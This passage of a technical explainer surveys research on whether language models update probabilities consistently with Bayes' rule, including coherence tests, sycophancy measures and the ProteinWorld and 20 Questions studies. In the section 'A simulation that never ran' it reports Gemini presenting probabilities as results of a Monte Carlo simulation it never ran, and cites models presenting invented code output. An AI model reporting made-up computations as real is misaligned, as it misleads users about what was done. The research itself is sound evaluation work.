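The stock experiment counts against the second assumption, at least for gpt-oss-120b. If no reply had a probability of one half or more, five attempts would all match less than about 6 percent of the time, but all five matched for 95 percent of the answers. A model that reasons before it answers can word its reasoning differently each time and still reach the same count. Goldstein's example also implies that averaging enough random replies would restore coherence, because the average tends towards the bottom row of the table. Averaging helped only a little in the experiment, so most of the contradictions must have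 had another cause.

The strict version of the conclusion may still hold. If one answer in twenty varies, independently of the others, about half of all 14-question sets will include at least one answer that varies, and even one can break coherence. But occasional small contradictions are much less serious than the title suggests. Goldstein also accepts that a capable model could stay coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. That weakens the paper's suggestion that people could use such bets to take resources from a hostile AI.

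Dragonevskiy explains these contradictions without relying on random output. Suppose one author believes a claim and writes 60 percent of the formal text about it, while another rejects it and writes 60 percent of the casual text. A model that has learned to predict this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal conversation and 0.4 in a casual one. A bettor can then buy a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, making a profit whether or not the claim is true. In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, changing the question's format or negating the claim allowed guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit bet. Dependence on wording also fits the effect of the coffee and battery remarks better than random sampling does.

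### What a coherent set can hide

A model that is certain of everything can easily be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Those probabilities are absurd, but no bettor can exploit them without taking a risk, because the forecaster might be right.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measured incoherence, partly because it was nearly certain about most claims. Dragonevskiy also trained smaller models to avoid Dutch books, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers until the training included a separate reward for calibration.

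The test also doesn't show whether a model updated correctly. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes coherence among beliefs held at the same time from the way beliefs change over time. The engineer who counts the error message twice has coherent probabilities both before and after she reads the log, and her only mistake is in how she updates from one set to the other.

A bettor who knows her habit can still exploit it by placing bets at two different times. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a case with three bets, and the same method works on the engineer:

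1. Before she opens the log, the bettor buys a $1 bet on the certificate from her for 28 cents, on the understanding that they cancel it if the log contains no error.
2. At the same time, the bettor pays her 35 cents for a bet that returns 42 cents if there is no error. That is a fair price at her probability of 0.8375.
3. If the error appears, she now puts the certificate at 0.70, so the bettor sells her a $1 bet on it for 70 cents.

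If there is no error, the second bet earns the bettor 7 cents. If there is one, the two certificate bets together gain 42 cents and the second bet loses 35, so the bettor again earns 7 cents. Andrews and Sarkar's test would give her a perfect score both before and after she read the log.

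## Checking updates against the model's own prior and likelihoods

The Dutch book test does not detect the engineer's double counting, but we can find it by checking her own numbers. Applying Bayes' rule to her prior and likelihoods gives a probability of 0.28 for the certificate, but she says 0.70.

Researchers can run the same check on a language model. They ask for its prior, the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, and its posterior. Then they calculate the posterior that the first two imply and compare it with the stated one. The check doesn't require knowing what happened to the server, so it also works on moral questions and on events that haven't happened yet.

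### An update in log odds

Suppose a model has only two causes to consider, the certificate and the bad release, and gives the same numbers as the engineer: prior odds of 1 to 10 and a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

new log odds = old log odds + log likelihood ratio

The model should therefore update by the log likelihood ratio computed from its own likelihoods, here 2.20. The table compares this correct update with two faulty ones.

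| | Odds, certificate to release | Probability of certificate | Log odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 10 | 0.09 | −2.30 | |
| Exact update | 9 to 10 | 0.47 | −0.11 | +2.20 |
| Half-sized update | 3 to 10 | 0.23 | −1.20 | +1.10 |
| Error counted twice | 81 to 10 | 0.89 | +2.09 | +4.39 |

Counting the error twice exactly doubles the change in log-odds. This pattern would not be visible in probabilities, because the same evidence moves a belief near 0.5 much further than one near 0 or 1.

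A single mismatch is weak evidence, because models often give different numbers when asked the same question again. Researchers need to check many updates and decide how to summarize the results.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) summarize them with a correlation in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, so they read the probabilities from the models' predictions instead of asking for numbers.

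One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite novelist. For Jane Austen, they take three readings, each from a separate run of the model:

1. For the prior, the text ends "My favourite author is", and they read the probability that "Jane Austen" comes next.
2. For the likelihood, the text already names Austen as the favourite and ends "I prefer reading". They read the probability of the evidence, "social observers".
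3. For the posterior, the text includes that preference and again ends "My favourite author is". They read the probability of "Jane Austen" once more.

A name or phrase usually takes several tokens, so its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The researchers repeat the readings for a second author, such as William Shakespeare, and use the ratios between the two authors' readings so that they don't have to list every author the speaker might have chosen.

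GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories like this one. Each has at least five names, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening contexts, and some of the evidence favours none of the names. Combining them gives 6,460 comparisons per model. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the log likelihood ratio and the actual change in log odds across all of these comparisons.

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, except for one reversal between two versions of GPT-2. Its correlation with the log of the parameter count was 0.91. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope is the average change in log odds for each unit of change that the likelihoods required, so exact updating would give a slope of 1.

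| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Even the best of these models updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the comparisons. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers warn against extending the trend to larger models or to models with further training.

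### A perfect correlation with half-sized updates

The slopes matter because a correlation shows only whether larger likelihood ratios go with proportionally larger updates. It doesn't show whether the updates are the right size. Here is a model that starts from even odds each time and always makes half the required change in log odds:

| Likelihood ratio | Required change | Actual change | Exact posterior | Stated posterior |
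|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +2.20 | +1.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | +1.39 | +0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1/9 | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The correlation between the required and actual changes is exactly 1, even though every posterior is wrong. It would also be 1 if the model doubled every update. The model's errors add up over successive updates. After two independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 9 and 4, the exact posterior is 0.97, but the model's is 0.86.

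As an alternative, Imran and colleagues tried averaging the squared difference between the required and actual changes, but found that this gives good scores to uninformative models. If a model gives every token the same probability, all its likelihood ratios are 1, its beliefs never change, and its error is zero. The researchers suspect that a measure of this kind explains why an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Reporting the correlation and the slope together avoids both problems.

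All the slopes in their study were well below 1, so the models seem to have updated too little. The researchers don't know why, but they found that the slope was lower when the evidence was a less probable piece of text. Measurement error could also be part of the explanation, because random error in the likelihood ratios taken from token probabilities would lower the slope even for a model that follows Bayes' rule exactly. If that error caused all the scatter in the results for the larger Llama model, its true slope would be about 0.84 instead of 0.46. The true slope is probably somewhere between the two.

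### Does the stated or the calculated posterior predict better?

When the true answers are known, a researcher can also check which of the two posteriors is closer to them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, using medical records of people with and without diabetes. They showed seven models a random part of each record, such as age and weight, and read off each model's probability of diabetes. Then they revealed the rest of the record and read off the probability again. They also obtained each model's likelihoods for the new information.

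The typical gap between the stated and calculated posteriors was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the six models other than GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis worse than both the calculated posterior and the model's own prior, so their predictions would have been more accurate if they had ignored the second half of the record.

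The format may have made the models look worse than they are. The models had to answer with a single letter, T or F, and the researchers used the probabilities of those two tokens. The researchers also tried asking for a stated confidence, but the models often refused to give one on a medical question.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found nearly the opposite. They treat a language model as an information processing rule, a term from the statistician Arnold Zellner's 1988 work. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains that such a rule takes a prior and a likelihood and produces a new belief. On Zellner's measure, Bayes' rule is the only one that loses no information. For any other belief q, the loss is KL(q ‖ p), where p is the posterior calculated with Bayes' rule.

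In the two-cause example, the loss is 0 for the exact update, 0.13 for the half-sized update and 0.39 for counting the error twice. Chen and colleagues call a model's deviation from the Bayesian update the information processing gap. A small gap means that the new belief follows from the model's prior and likelihoods, but the belief may still be far from the truth.

One study compared several ways for a model to update on evidence. Some produced exact or nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned in training. Surprisingly, the heuristic updates often led to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation did.

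### Why a heuristic can beat exact calculation

Suppose the model's stated probability that a bad release produces the error is 10 percent, but the true figure is 45 percent. The correct likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.45 = 2, so the odds for the certificate should be 2 to 10, a probability of 0.17. Exact calculation from the model's own likelihoods gives 0.47. The half-sized update gives 0.23, which is much closer to 0.17.

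The half-sized update also has the better average Brier score, 0.14 against 0.23. The model overrated the evidence, so updating too little reduced the resulting error. If the model had underrated the evidence, updating too little would have made its prediction worse.

When the prior and likelihoods are correct, Bayes' rule gives the true probability, and no other stated probability has a better average Brier score. So if a heuristic consistently scores better, the model's prior or likelihoods must be wrong, rather than the rule. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the language models' probabilistic models of the world are misspecified.

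We can know that something is wrong without knowing which part. The likelihoods may be off, as in the example, the calculation may count a copied log entry twice, or the prior may be wrong. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave models sequences of flips of a biased coin and found that the updates were broadly Bayesian, with most of the deviation coming from poor priors.

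A model's direct answer may also draw on knowledge that its likelihoods leave out. People who write about server failures usually start from an error message and discuss what caused it. They rarely say how often each cause produces each message. A model that learned from such text could plausibly be better at inferring the cause from a message than at estimating how often a cause produces that message.

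The diabetes results are compatible with this explanation, since the likelihoods there were apparently good enough, and the models' direct updates bad enough, that calculation helped. Anyone who plans to have a separate program calculate updates from a language model's likelihoods should therefore first compare both the program's updates and the model's direct updates with known outcomes. Another option is to test the model on problems where a known process produces the evidence, as Filbry and colleagues did, so that the correct likelihoods don't have to come from the model.

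### Updates with an exponent

The half-sized update is the same as raising the likelihood ratio to the power 0.5, since the square root of 9 is 3. Statisticians sometimes do this deliberately when they don't fully trust their likelihoods. *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference* (Farmer, Kochar and Lee, 2026) reports that language models do something similar without being told to.

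They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 questions from four sets of science, mathematics and reasoning problems. The model assigned probabilities to several candidate answers, saw the result of a check on them, and assigned new probabilities. Across 3,921 usable revisions, the new beliefs roughly followed this formula:

new belief ∝ (old belief × evidence)^α

An exact update has α = 1. Across the eight combinations of model and problem set, α averaged 1.16 and ranged from 1.03 to 1.31, which suggests slight overreaction.

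In this formula, the exponent applies to the old belief as well as to the evidence, so the belief can change even when the evidence favours neither answer. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.90 and then sees such evidence, raising both to the power 1.16 moves the belief to 0.93. Raising only the evidence to that power would leave it at 0.90. The researchers also tried fitting separate exponents for the two, but they couldn't estimate them reliably when the old beliefs were nearly equal across the answers.

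The value of α deserves less trust than the shape of the formula, because the researchers chose the likelihoods themselves. They assumed that the check gave the correct answer a weight of 0.9 and split the remaining 0.1 among the others. The same revisions gave an α of 1.46 when they changed the 0.9 to 0.51, and 0.70 when they changed it to 0.99. Whether the models overreacted or underreacted therefore depends on how reliable one assumes the check to be. Even at 0.9, pooling all the revisions gave 1.03 instead of 1.16. The researchers could have tied α to each model's own likelihoods by asking the model how often such a check is right.

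In a separate experiment, GPT-4 revised its beliefs seven times on each of 198 problems, with simulated feedback each time. The exponent fell from 0.84 to 0.54. Farmer and colleagues welcome this, because they prove that under a fixed exponent below 1, repeated revisions settle short of certainty. Some of the fall may also be sensible updating, because repeated feedback on the same problem isn't independent, so a later verdict should count for less than the first.

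### Is agreeing with the user an update?

Language models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Researchers usually test for it by asking a model a question, adding the user's opinion, and counting how often the answer changes. But an opinion can be evidence. If a user says that a negotiation will fail, a reasonable listener might well raise their estimate of the probability of failure a little.

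Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to separate the two. A model gives the probability of an outcome under three prompts. The first contains only the evidence, the second adds that a named stranger believes the outcome will occur, and the third attributes that belief to the user instead. The shift from the first prompt to the second shows how much weight the model gives to an opinion in general, and the further shift from the second to the third is their measure of sycophancy.

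The table shows these shifts in log odds, averaged over three tasks: forecasting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country.

| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Further shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
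| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

A further shift of 1.16 would take a belief from 0.50 to 0.76, while 0.08 would take it only to 0.52. The comparison with a stranger affects the result most for GPT-4o mini. Its total shift was more than twice that of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the usual test would have made it look much more sycophantic, but nearly all of the difference came from its response to anyone's opinion.

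The control assumes that the user and the stranger are equally reliable. But a user who asks about a negotiation may be taking part in it, in which case it would be reasonable to give the user's view some extra weight.

Atwell and colleagues also calculate a posterior from each model's own prior and likelihoods and measure how far the model's stated posterior is from it. With no opinion in the prompt, the typical error ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed these errors by at most 6 points, and for some models it reduced them, so most of the inconsistency did not come from sycophancy. The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o mini had to say how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true, its error rose from 20 to 42 points.

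The researchers explain the mixed effect of users' opinions by splitting the cases. When an opinion raised a stated probability that was already too high, the error grew. When it raised one that was too low, the error usually shrank, which they call being right for the wrong reason. This pattern is hardly a discovery about the models, because raising a number that is already above its target always increases the error, and raising one that is too low reduces the error unless it overshoots. It is still a useful warning against judging sycophancy by error alone.

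A more serious problem is that the calculated posterior leaves out the user's opinion. It is the same under all three prompts, so this part of the test treats any response to an opinion as an error. A better version would also ask for the likelihoods of the opinion. Suppose a model's stated probability that a user would predict failure is 60 percent for negotiations that fail and 40 percent for those that succeed. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a shift of 0.41 in log odds would be reasonable deference, and only a larger shift would count as sycophancy.

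Training can reduce the user's influence but increase a stranger's. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on those of its own answers that best matched its calculated posteriors. The further shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, because the model had mostly learned to agree with everyone. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, lowered the further shift to 0.41 and raised the shift for a stranger's opinion to 0.29.

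Both methods reward agreement with the model's own likelihoods. If those are wrong, as Chen and colleagues found, the training could make a model more consistent but less accurate.

### Likelihoods of zero

The comparison can fail when a model gives a likelihood of exactly 0 or 1. This happened in almost every trial of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), which repeated an earlier study of people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, read that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

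In 99 to 100 percent of trials, the models said that 0 percent of nurses perform surgery. Dividing by zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the calculated posterior is 100 percent whatever the prior was. People in the original study tended to say that some nurses do, which kept their ratios finite. In a second scenario, about pilots and flight attendants talking to air traffic control, the ratio was infinite in 99 percent of trials for GPT-4o and 96 percent for Claude.

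When Claude gave its posterior before its likelihoods, the median was 95 percent. Whether that is a good update depends on the measure. It is only 5 percentage points from the calculated 100 percent, but infinitely far from it in log odds. Zellner's loss is also infinite, because the model gives 5 percent to a possibility whose calculated probability is zero.

Limiting how close a probability can get to 0 or 1 removes the infinity, but as with KL divergence, the result then depends on the limit. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses a limit of 0.001 when it converts probabilities to log odds and repeats the calculation with one in a million. Suppose a model moves from 0.67 to 0.95 when its likelihoods imply 1. It has made 36 percent of the required change in log odds under the first limit, but 17 percent under the second. The paper's main score avoids this by using the squared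 difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.0025 here under either limit.

A stated 0 percent may be a rounded number. Someone who says that 0 percent of nurses perform surgery probably wouldn't rule out a single exception. Asking how many nurses in 100,000 perform surgery would let the model give a small nonzero number, and researchers could then report separately how often it still answers zero.

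The order of the questions also matters. When Vitali and Banaji asked for the likelihoods first, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 100 percent. Each session was one continuous conversation, so Claude's earlier answer ruling out nurses performing surgery was still in its context. Its answers agreed perfectly with Bayes' rule, but asking for the likelihoods had changed the belief the researchers wanted to measure.

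## Comparing the model with a computed posterior: 20 Questions and ProteinWorld

Researchers who design the process that generates the evidence know the correct likelihoods, so they don't have to get them from the model. Filbry and colleagues did this with a set of invented proteins. They also tested models on the game 20 Questions, where the likelihoods have to come from the model.

### Two guessing games

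ProteinWorld has eight classes of protein, eight attributes and six experiments. It uses made-up names, such as Xylocorein and Helix-Torsion Index, so that models can't have read about them. The prompt gives the prior, each attribute's range of values in each class, and the experimental results so far. The model then states a probability for each class.

In the simple version, each attribute follows a bell curve with a known centre and width within each class, and each experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. The likelihood for a class is the height of its curve at that value. In an example with four equally probable classes, an experiment reveals a Helix-Torsion Index of −1.47. At that value, the curve's height is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two classes. Xylocorein's posterior is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967, and Nebulase's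 is 0.033.

In the hard version, attributes depend on one another, and each experiment gives a noisy result that mixes at least two of them. Finding a likelihood requires averaging over every combination of attribute values, and there is no formula for this average, so the researchers estimated it with Monte Carlo simulation. They drew 30,000 imaginary proteins from each class, calculated the probability of the observed result for each protein, and averaged these probabilities.

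In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. It writes its own list of candidate animals, adds more after each answer, and drops those that no longer fit. It gives each candidate a probability of fitting all the answers so far, and the researchers rescale these probabilities to add up to one.

The reference posterior is computed by asking the model about each question separately. Suppose the candidates are a sea otter and a capybara, and the answers show that the animal lives in water and is active by day. The model gives those answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 for the otter, and 0.5 and 0.8 for the capybara. The products are 0.81 and 0.40. With equal priors, the reference posterior is therefore 0.67 for the otter and 0.33 for the capybara. If the model had instead given each animal a probability of 0.9 of fitting the whole history, its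 own posterior would be 0.50 for each.

This comparison tests whether the model's judgement of the whole history agrees with its judgements of the parts. If the model is wrong about capybaras, the error affects both sides, so the comparison may not reveal it. An animal missing from the list has no probability on either side, so the comparison can't detect the omission.

The reference can also be wrong. If the game includes both "Is it large?" and "Is it heavy?", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 for the capybara each time. The reference multiplies these to get 0.36. But the two questions are nearly the same, so the probability of "yes" to both should be closer to 0.6. Some of the measured inconsistency may come from this double counting in the reference.

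### Three measures

The researchers first check coherence by looking for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. They then measure the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the model's. They use the direction that heavily penalizes ruling out a hypothesis the evidence still supports, because no later evidence could raise its probability above zero.

Their third measure is how much the model's errors worsen its choice of experiments. At each step, the procedure favours the experiment that should reduce uncertainty most, given the current beliefs. With eight equally likely animals, a question that splits them four and four always leaves four, while asking about one particular animal leaves seven animals seven times out of eight. If the model wrongly rules out all but two animals, it may waste its next question on separating those two.

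The researchers therefore also ran an exact Bayesian investigator that chose its own experiments, and compared the probabilities that it and the model gave to the true answer. A model that becomes confident too early can still do better in a single run by luck, so they averaged over 40 runs of each game. In ProteinWorld, the 40 runs covered five generated worlds, and each of the eight classes was the true answer once per world.

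### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues checked coherence with forecasting questions in 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, two wordings of the same event must get the same probability, and a stricter version of an event can't get a higher probability than a looser one.

When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. It also gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88 percent chance that it would not.

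When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10 percent of scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did so in one of the 30.

The rates for separate conversations overstate how serious the problem is. Any difference counts as a violation, however small, and the models' output was partly random. A few of the pairs also aren't exact opposites. In one pair, the questions are whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as head of Tesla and whether he will "still be" its head on a later date. If he resigned, both answers would be no.

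The low rates within one conversation are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35 percent only has to subtract it from 100. Filbry and colleagues argue that consistency within one conversation is enough for their purposes, since the model receives the hypotheses, prior and evidence and returns the posterior in the same conversation. That is true of ProteinWorld, but in 20 Questions the posterior combines separate answers about each animal, so inconsistency between requests could still affect it.

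### Answering with and without written reasoning

Five open models first had to state their probabilities without any written working. Their KL divergence became large after a few experiments in both games. By the end, every model gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the exact investigator did. The weaker models finished 20 Questions with almost no success.

In the small protein example, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the two correctly and was right to exclude the other two classes, but its odds were less than 2 to 1 when they should have been 29 to 1. Its log odds changed by about a sixth of the required amount.

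With reasoning switched on, Gemma wrote out the normal distribution formula for each class and got exactly the right probabilities, 0.967 and 0.033. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the KL divergence between the computed posterior and the beliefs of the three models that could reason was near zero, however many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B also matched the exact investigator's success throughout. The remaining errors occurred when a model made an arithmetic mistake or reached its token limit before dividing by the total. The models also kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would use a lot of compute in a long investigation.

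Reasoning helped in 20 Questions too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers also elicited probabilities differently, using the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for models without reasoning and stated numbers for models with it. A model can easily get a perfect consistency score by stating a probability of 1 for every surviving animal, both on each question and on the whole history.

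The results after ten questions are also hard to interpret. The researchers stopped recording KL divergence once a model guessed the animal, so the later averages come only from the games it found difficult.

They used the same game to test whether models still need outside help with their beliefs. In BED-LLM, an earlier system, the model proposes animals and questions and judges how each animal would answer, while a separate program turns those judgements into beliefs and estimates how informative each question would be. Three reasoning models that received the whole procedure as a single prompt identified the animal about as often as they did with BED-LLM, and sometimes more often. The separate program therefore no longer seems necessary for winning the game, but a correct guess doesn't show that the model's probabilities were right.

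### A simulation that never ran

The hard version of ProteinWorld needs a simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro first attempted it without any way to run code. In one example, it was given four equally probable classes and the results of two experiments. It correctly set up the problem and concluded that no formula would work. Google's interface returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, which continues, "So, it's time to reach for Monte Carlo integration."

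Gemini then described drawing samples and averaging them, and gave final probabilities as if a simulation had produced them. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from rough approximations. In a third condition, they let it run Python code. The table shows the three results. The last row is calculated from the rounded probabilities, using the researchers' floor of one in a million.

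| Class | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL from reference | | 1.1 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

The made-up simulation gave Somatoplexin a probability of 85 percent, when the correct figure was 26 percent, and gave the most probable class only 10 percent. This is invented evidence, like DeepSeek R1's imaginary guess in Mastermind, but here the model invented the output of a calculation. A reader would have trouble spotting the invention, because the method was appropriate and the numbers look like real simulation output.

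KL divergence exposed Gemini's made-up probabilities in this case only because they were badly wrong. If they had happened to fall near the reference, Gemini would have scored well. Checking the log of tool calls is much more direct, since it would show that no program ran.

Filbry and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it isn't universal, since Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to approximations. The behaviour also occurs outside experiments. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites four real conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running a user's code. Some users challenged fabrications of this general kind, while others didn't comment on them.

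Telling Gemini not to simulate removed the fiction but led to a different mistake. One of the two experiments had come out as 0, which is more likely when a protein's torsion index is positive. Luminase and Somatoplexin nearly always have a negative index, so Gemini gave both a probability of zero. Filbry and colleagues say it ignored the chance of the index changing sign, but that can't be the main reason for Luminase, whose average index is five standard deviations below zero. The better explanation is that Gemini ignored the noise in the experiment. By the published formulas, the experiment comes out as 0 about one time in ten for Luminase and a little over one time in four for Chronocortin. The result should therefore have multiplied the odds of Chronocortin over Luminase by less than 3, but Gemini treated it as ruling Luminase out.

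Which of these two failures looks worse depends on the direction of the KL divergence. In the direction the researchers used, ruling out two classes that were still possible scores 4.9 and the made-up simulation scores 1.1. Swapping the two distributions changes the scores to about 0.6 and 0.8, so the made-up simulation looks worse.

When it could use code, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million imaginary proteins from each class. Across the hard worlds, its KL divergence fell close to zero and its success matched the exact investigator's. This comparison used only one model, from 2025.

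Some of the small remaining difference may not be Gemini's error. The reference calculation multiplies a separate likelihood for each experiment, which is correct only if the results are independent once the class is fixed. Both experiments here depend on the same two hidden attributes. If they measured one protein with one set of attributes, the first result gives some information about the second even when the class is known. Gemini's program accounted for this by multiplying the likelihoods for each imaginary protein before averaging. In this example the correction is only a few percentage points, too small to explain the errors in either failed attempt.

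### What the coin flips showed

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues compared models with exact updates in a much simpler setting, flips of a biased coin. They used small open models that did not write out their reasoning, and read off the probability the models assigned to the next flip being heads.

Every model initially favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, the models without instruction training mostly ignored this and kept the probability of heads at roughly 60 to 80 percent. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the coin always or never landed on heads. Showing actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips reduced the error considerably, but a hundred didn't fully remove it.

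A bad prior can produce this pattern even if every update is correct. Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to having already seen seven heads in ten flips, and the model then sees two heads in ten real flips. The exact update gives (7 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 0.45, still far from the 0.20 in the data. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviation they found to bad priors.

But their own results show the updates weren't exact either. In another test, they changed the coin from 75 percent heads to 25 percent after 50 flips and estimated how quickly each model discounted older flips. Depending on the model, a flip kept between 0.31 and 0.91 of its weight at each step, where 1 would mean no forgetting. At 0.31, a flip three steps back counts 3 percent as much as the newest one. Some forgetting is sensible when a coin can change, but a memory of one or two flips is too short to estimate the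 coin's bias reliably.

The coin-flip and ProteinWorld results differ most on probabilities stated in the prompt, which the coin-flip models often ignored and the ProteinWorld reasoning models used almost perfectly. The ProteinWorld models were also newer, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of written reasoning from other improvements. But some of these newer models did badly with reasoning switched off, so written reasoning clearly matters.

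### When nobody supplies the probabilities

ProteinWorld gives the model a complete list of hypotheses, a prior, and a formula for every likelihood. In most real investigations, the harder job is working out what each explanation predicts.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven models investigate simulated networks of 20 genes, each with one hidden fault, by raising, lowering or blocking genes and watching the effects. In 91 percent of the sessions where an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, the model ran at least one such experiment before diagnosing the fault, but only 30 percent of those diagnoses were right. In one session, the model tested its suspected gene in three ways, got results that favoured the true fault each time, and still named that gene 14 experiments later.

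The researchers then showed all seven models the same records of 43 investigations and varied how much help they gave:

| What the model received with the record | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The two causes only | 51–74% |
| Neither | 37–77% |

Every model did worse when it had to derive the predictions itself. In Bayesian terms, the models could use likelihoods but had trouble producing them. However, they had only 1,024 tokens for each answer, and ProteinWorld shows that a model can do much better with a longer answer. These models also lacked the network's formulas, so longer answers might not have been enough.

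The models were also poor at recognizing uninformative results. When both causes predicted almost the same value, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the odds should have barely changed. The models correctly called such results undecided only 30 to 53 percent of the time, and usually picked the cause whose prediction was slightly closer.

Invented names such as Xylocorein remove another difficulty, because a model has no prior beliefs about them. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents questions about real cell data, then removed or reversed the evidence for the correct answer. Agents running on Claude models answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the data and 83 percent without any. They answered correctly and also responded to both changes in only 41 percent of cases. When the researchers hid the gene names on ten tasks, the share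 of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent.

The 41 percent may make the agents look worse than they are. As in the deletion experiments, strong background knowledge can justify keeping an answer. Zhang and Li also didn't ask for probabilities, which could have shown that the agents became less confident. Neither explanation applies to other failures. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules, including the correct one, then guessed without consulting it.

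A program can do the multiplication in Bayes' rule, but something still has to supply the likelihoods. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to supply them for 80 forecasting questions, with evidence from web searches. For each batch of search results, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. A program turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and applied Bayes' rule. The best version had an average Brier score of 0.117, better than the 0.136 of the starting probabilities but clearly worse than the 0.088 of a model that simply wrote down a new probability after each search.

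Typicality ratings are only a rough substitute for likelihoods, so this result is stronger evidence against the ratings than against Bayes' rule. Successive searches also tend to return overlapping information, which the program would count more than once. The best version of the program allowed for this by shrinking every update to 35 percent of its calculated size. It still lost, even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing that figure using the same 80 questions.

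## Learning a person's preferences over several turns: flight recommendations and BayesBench

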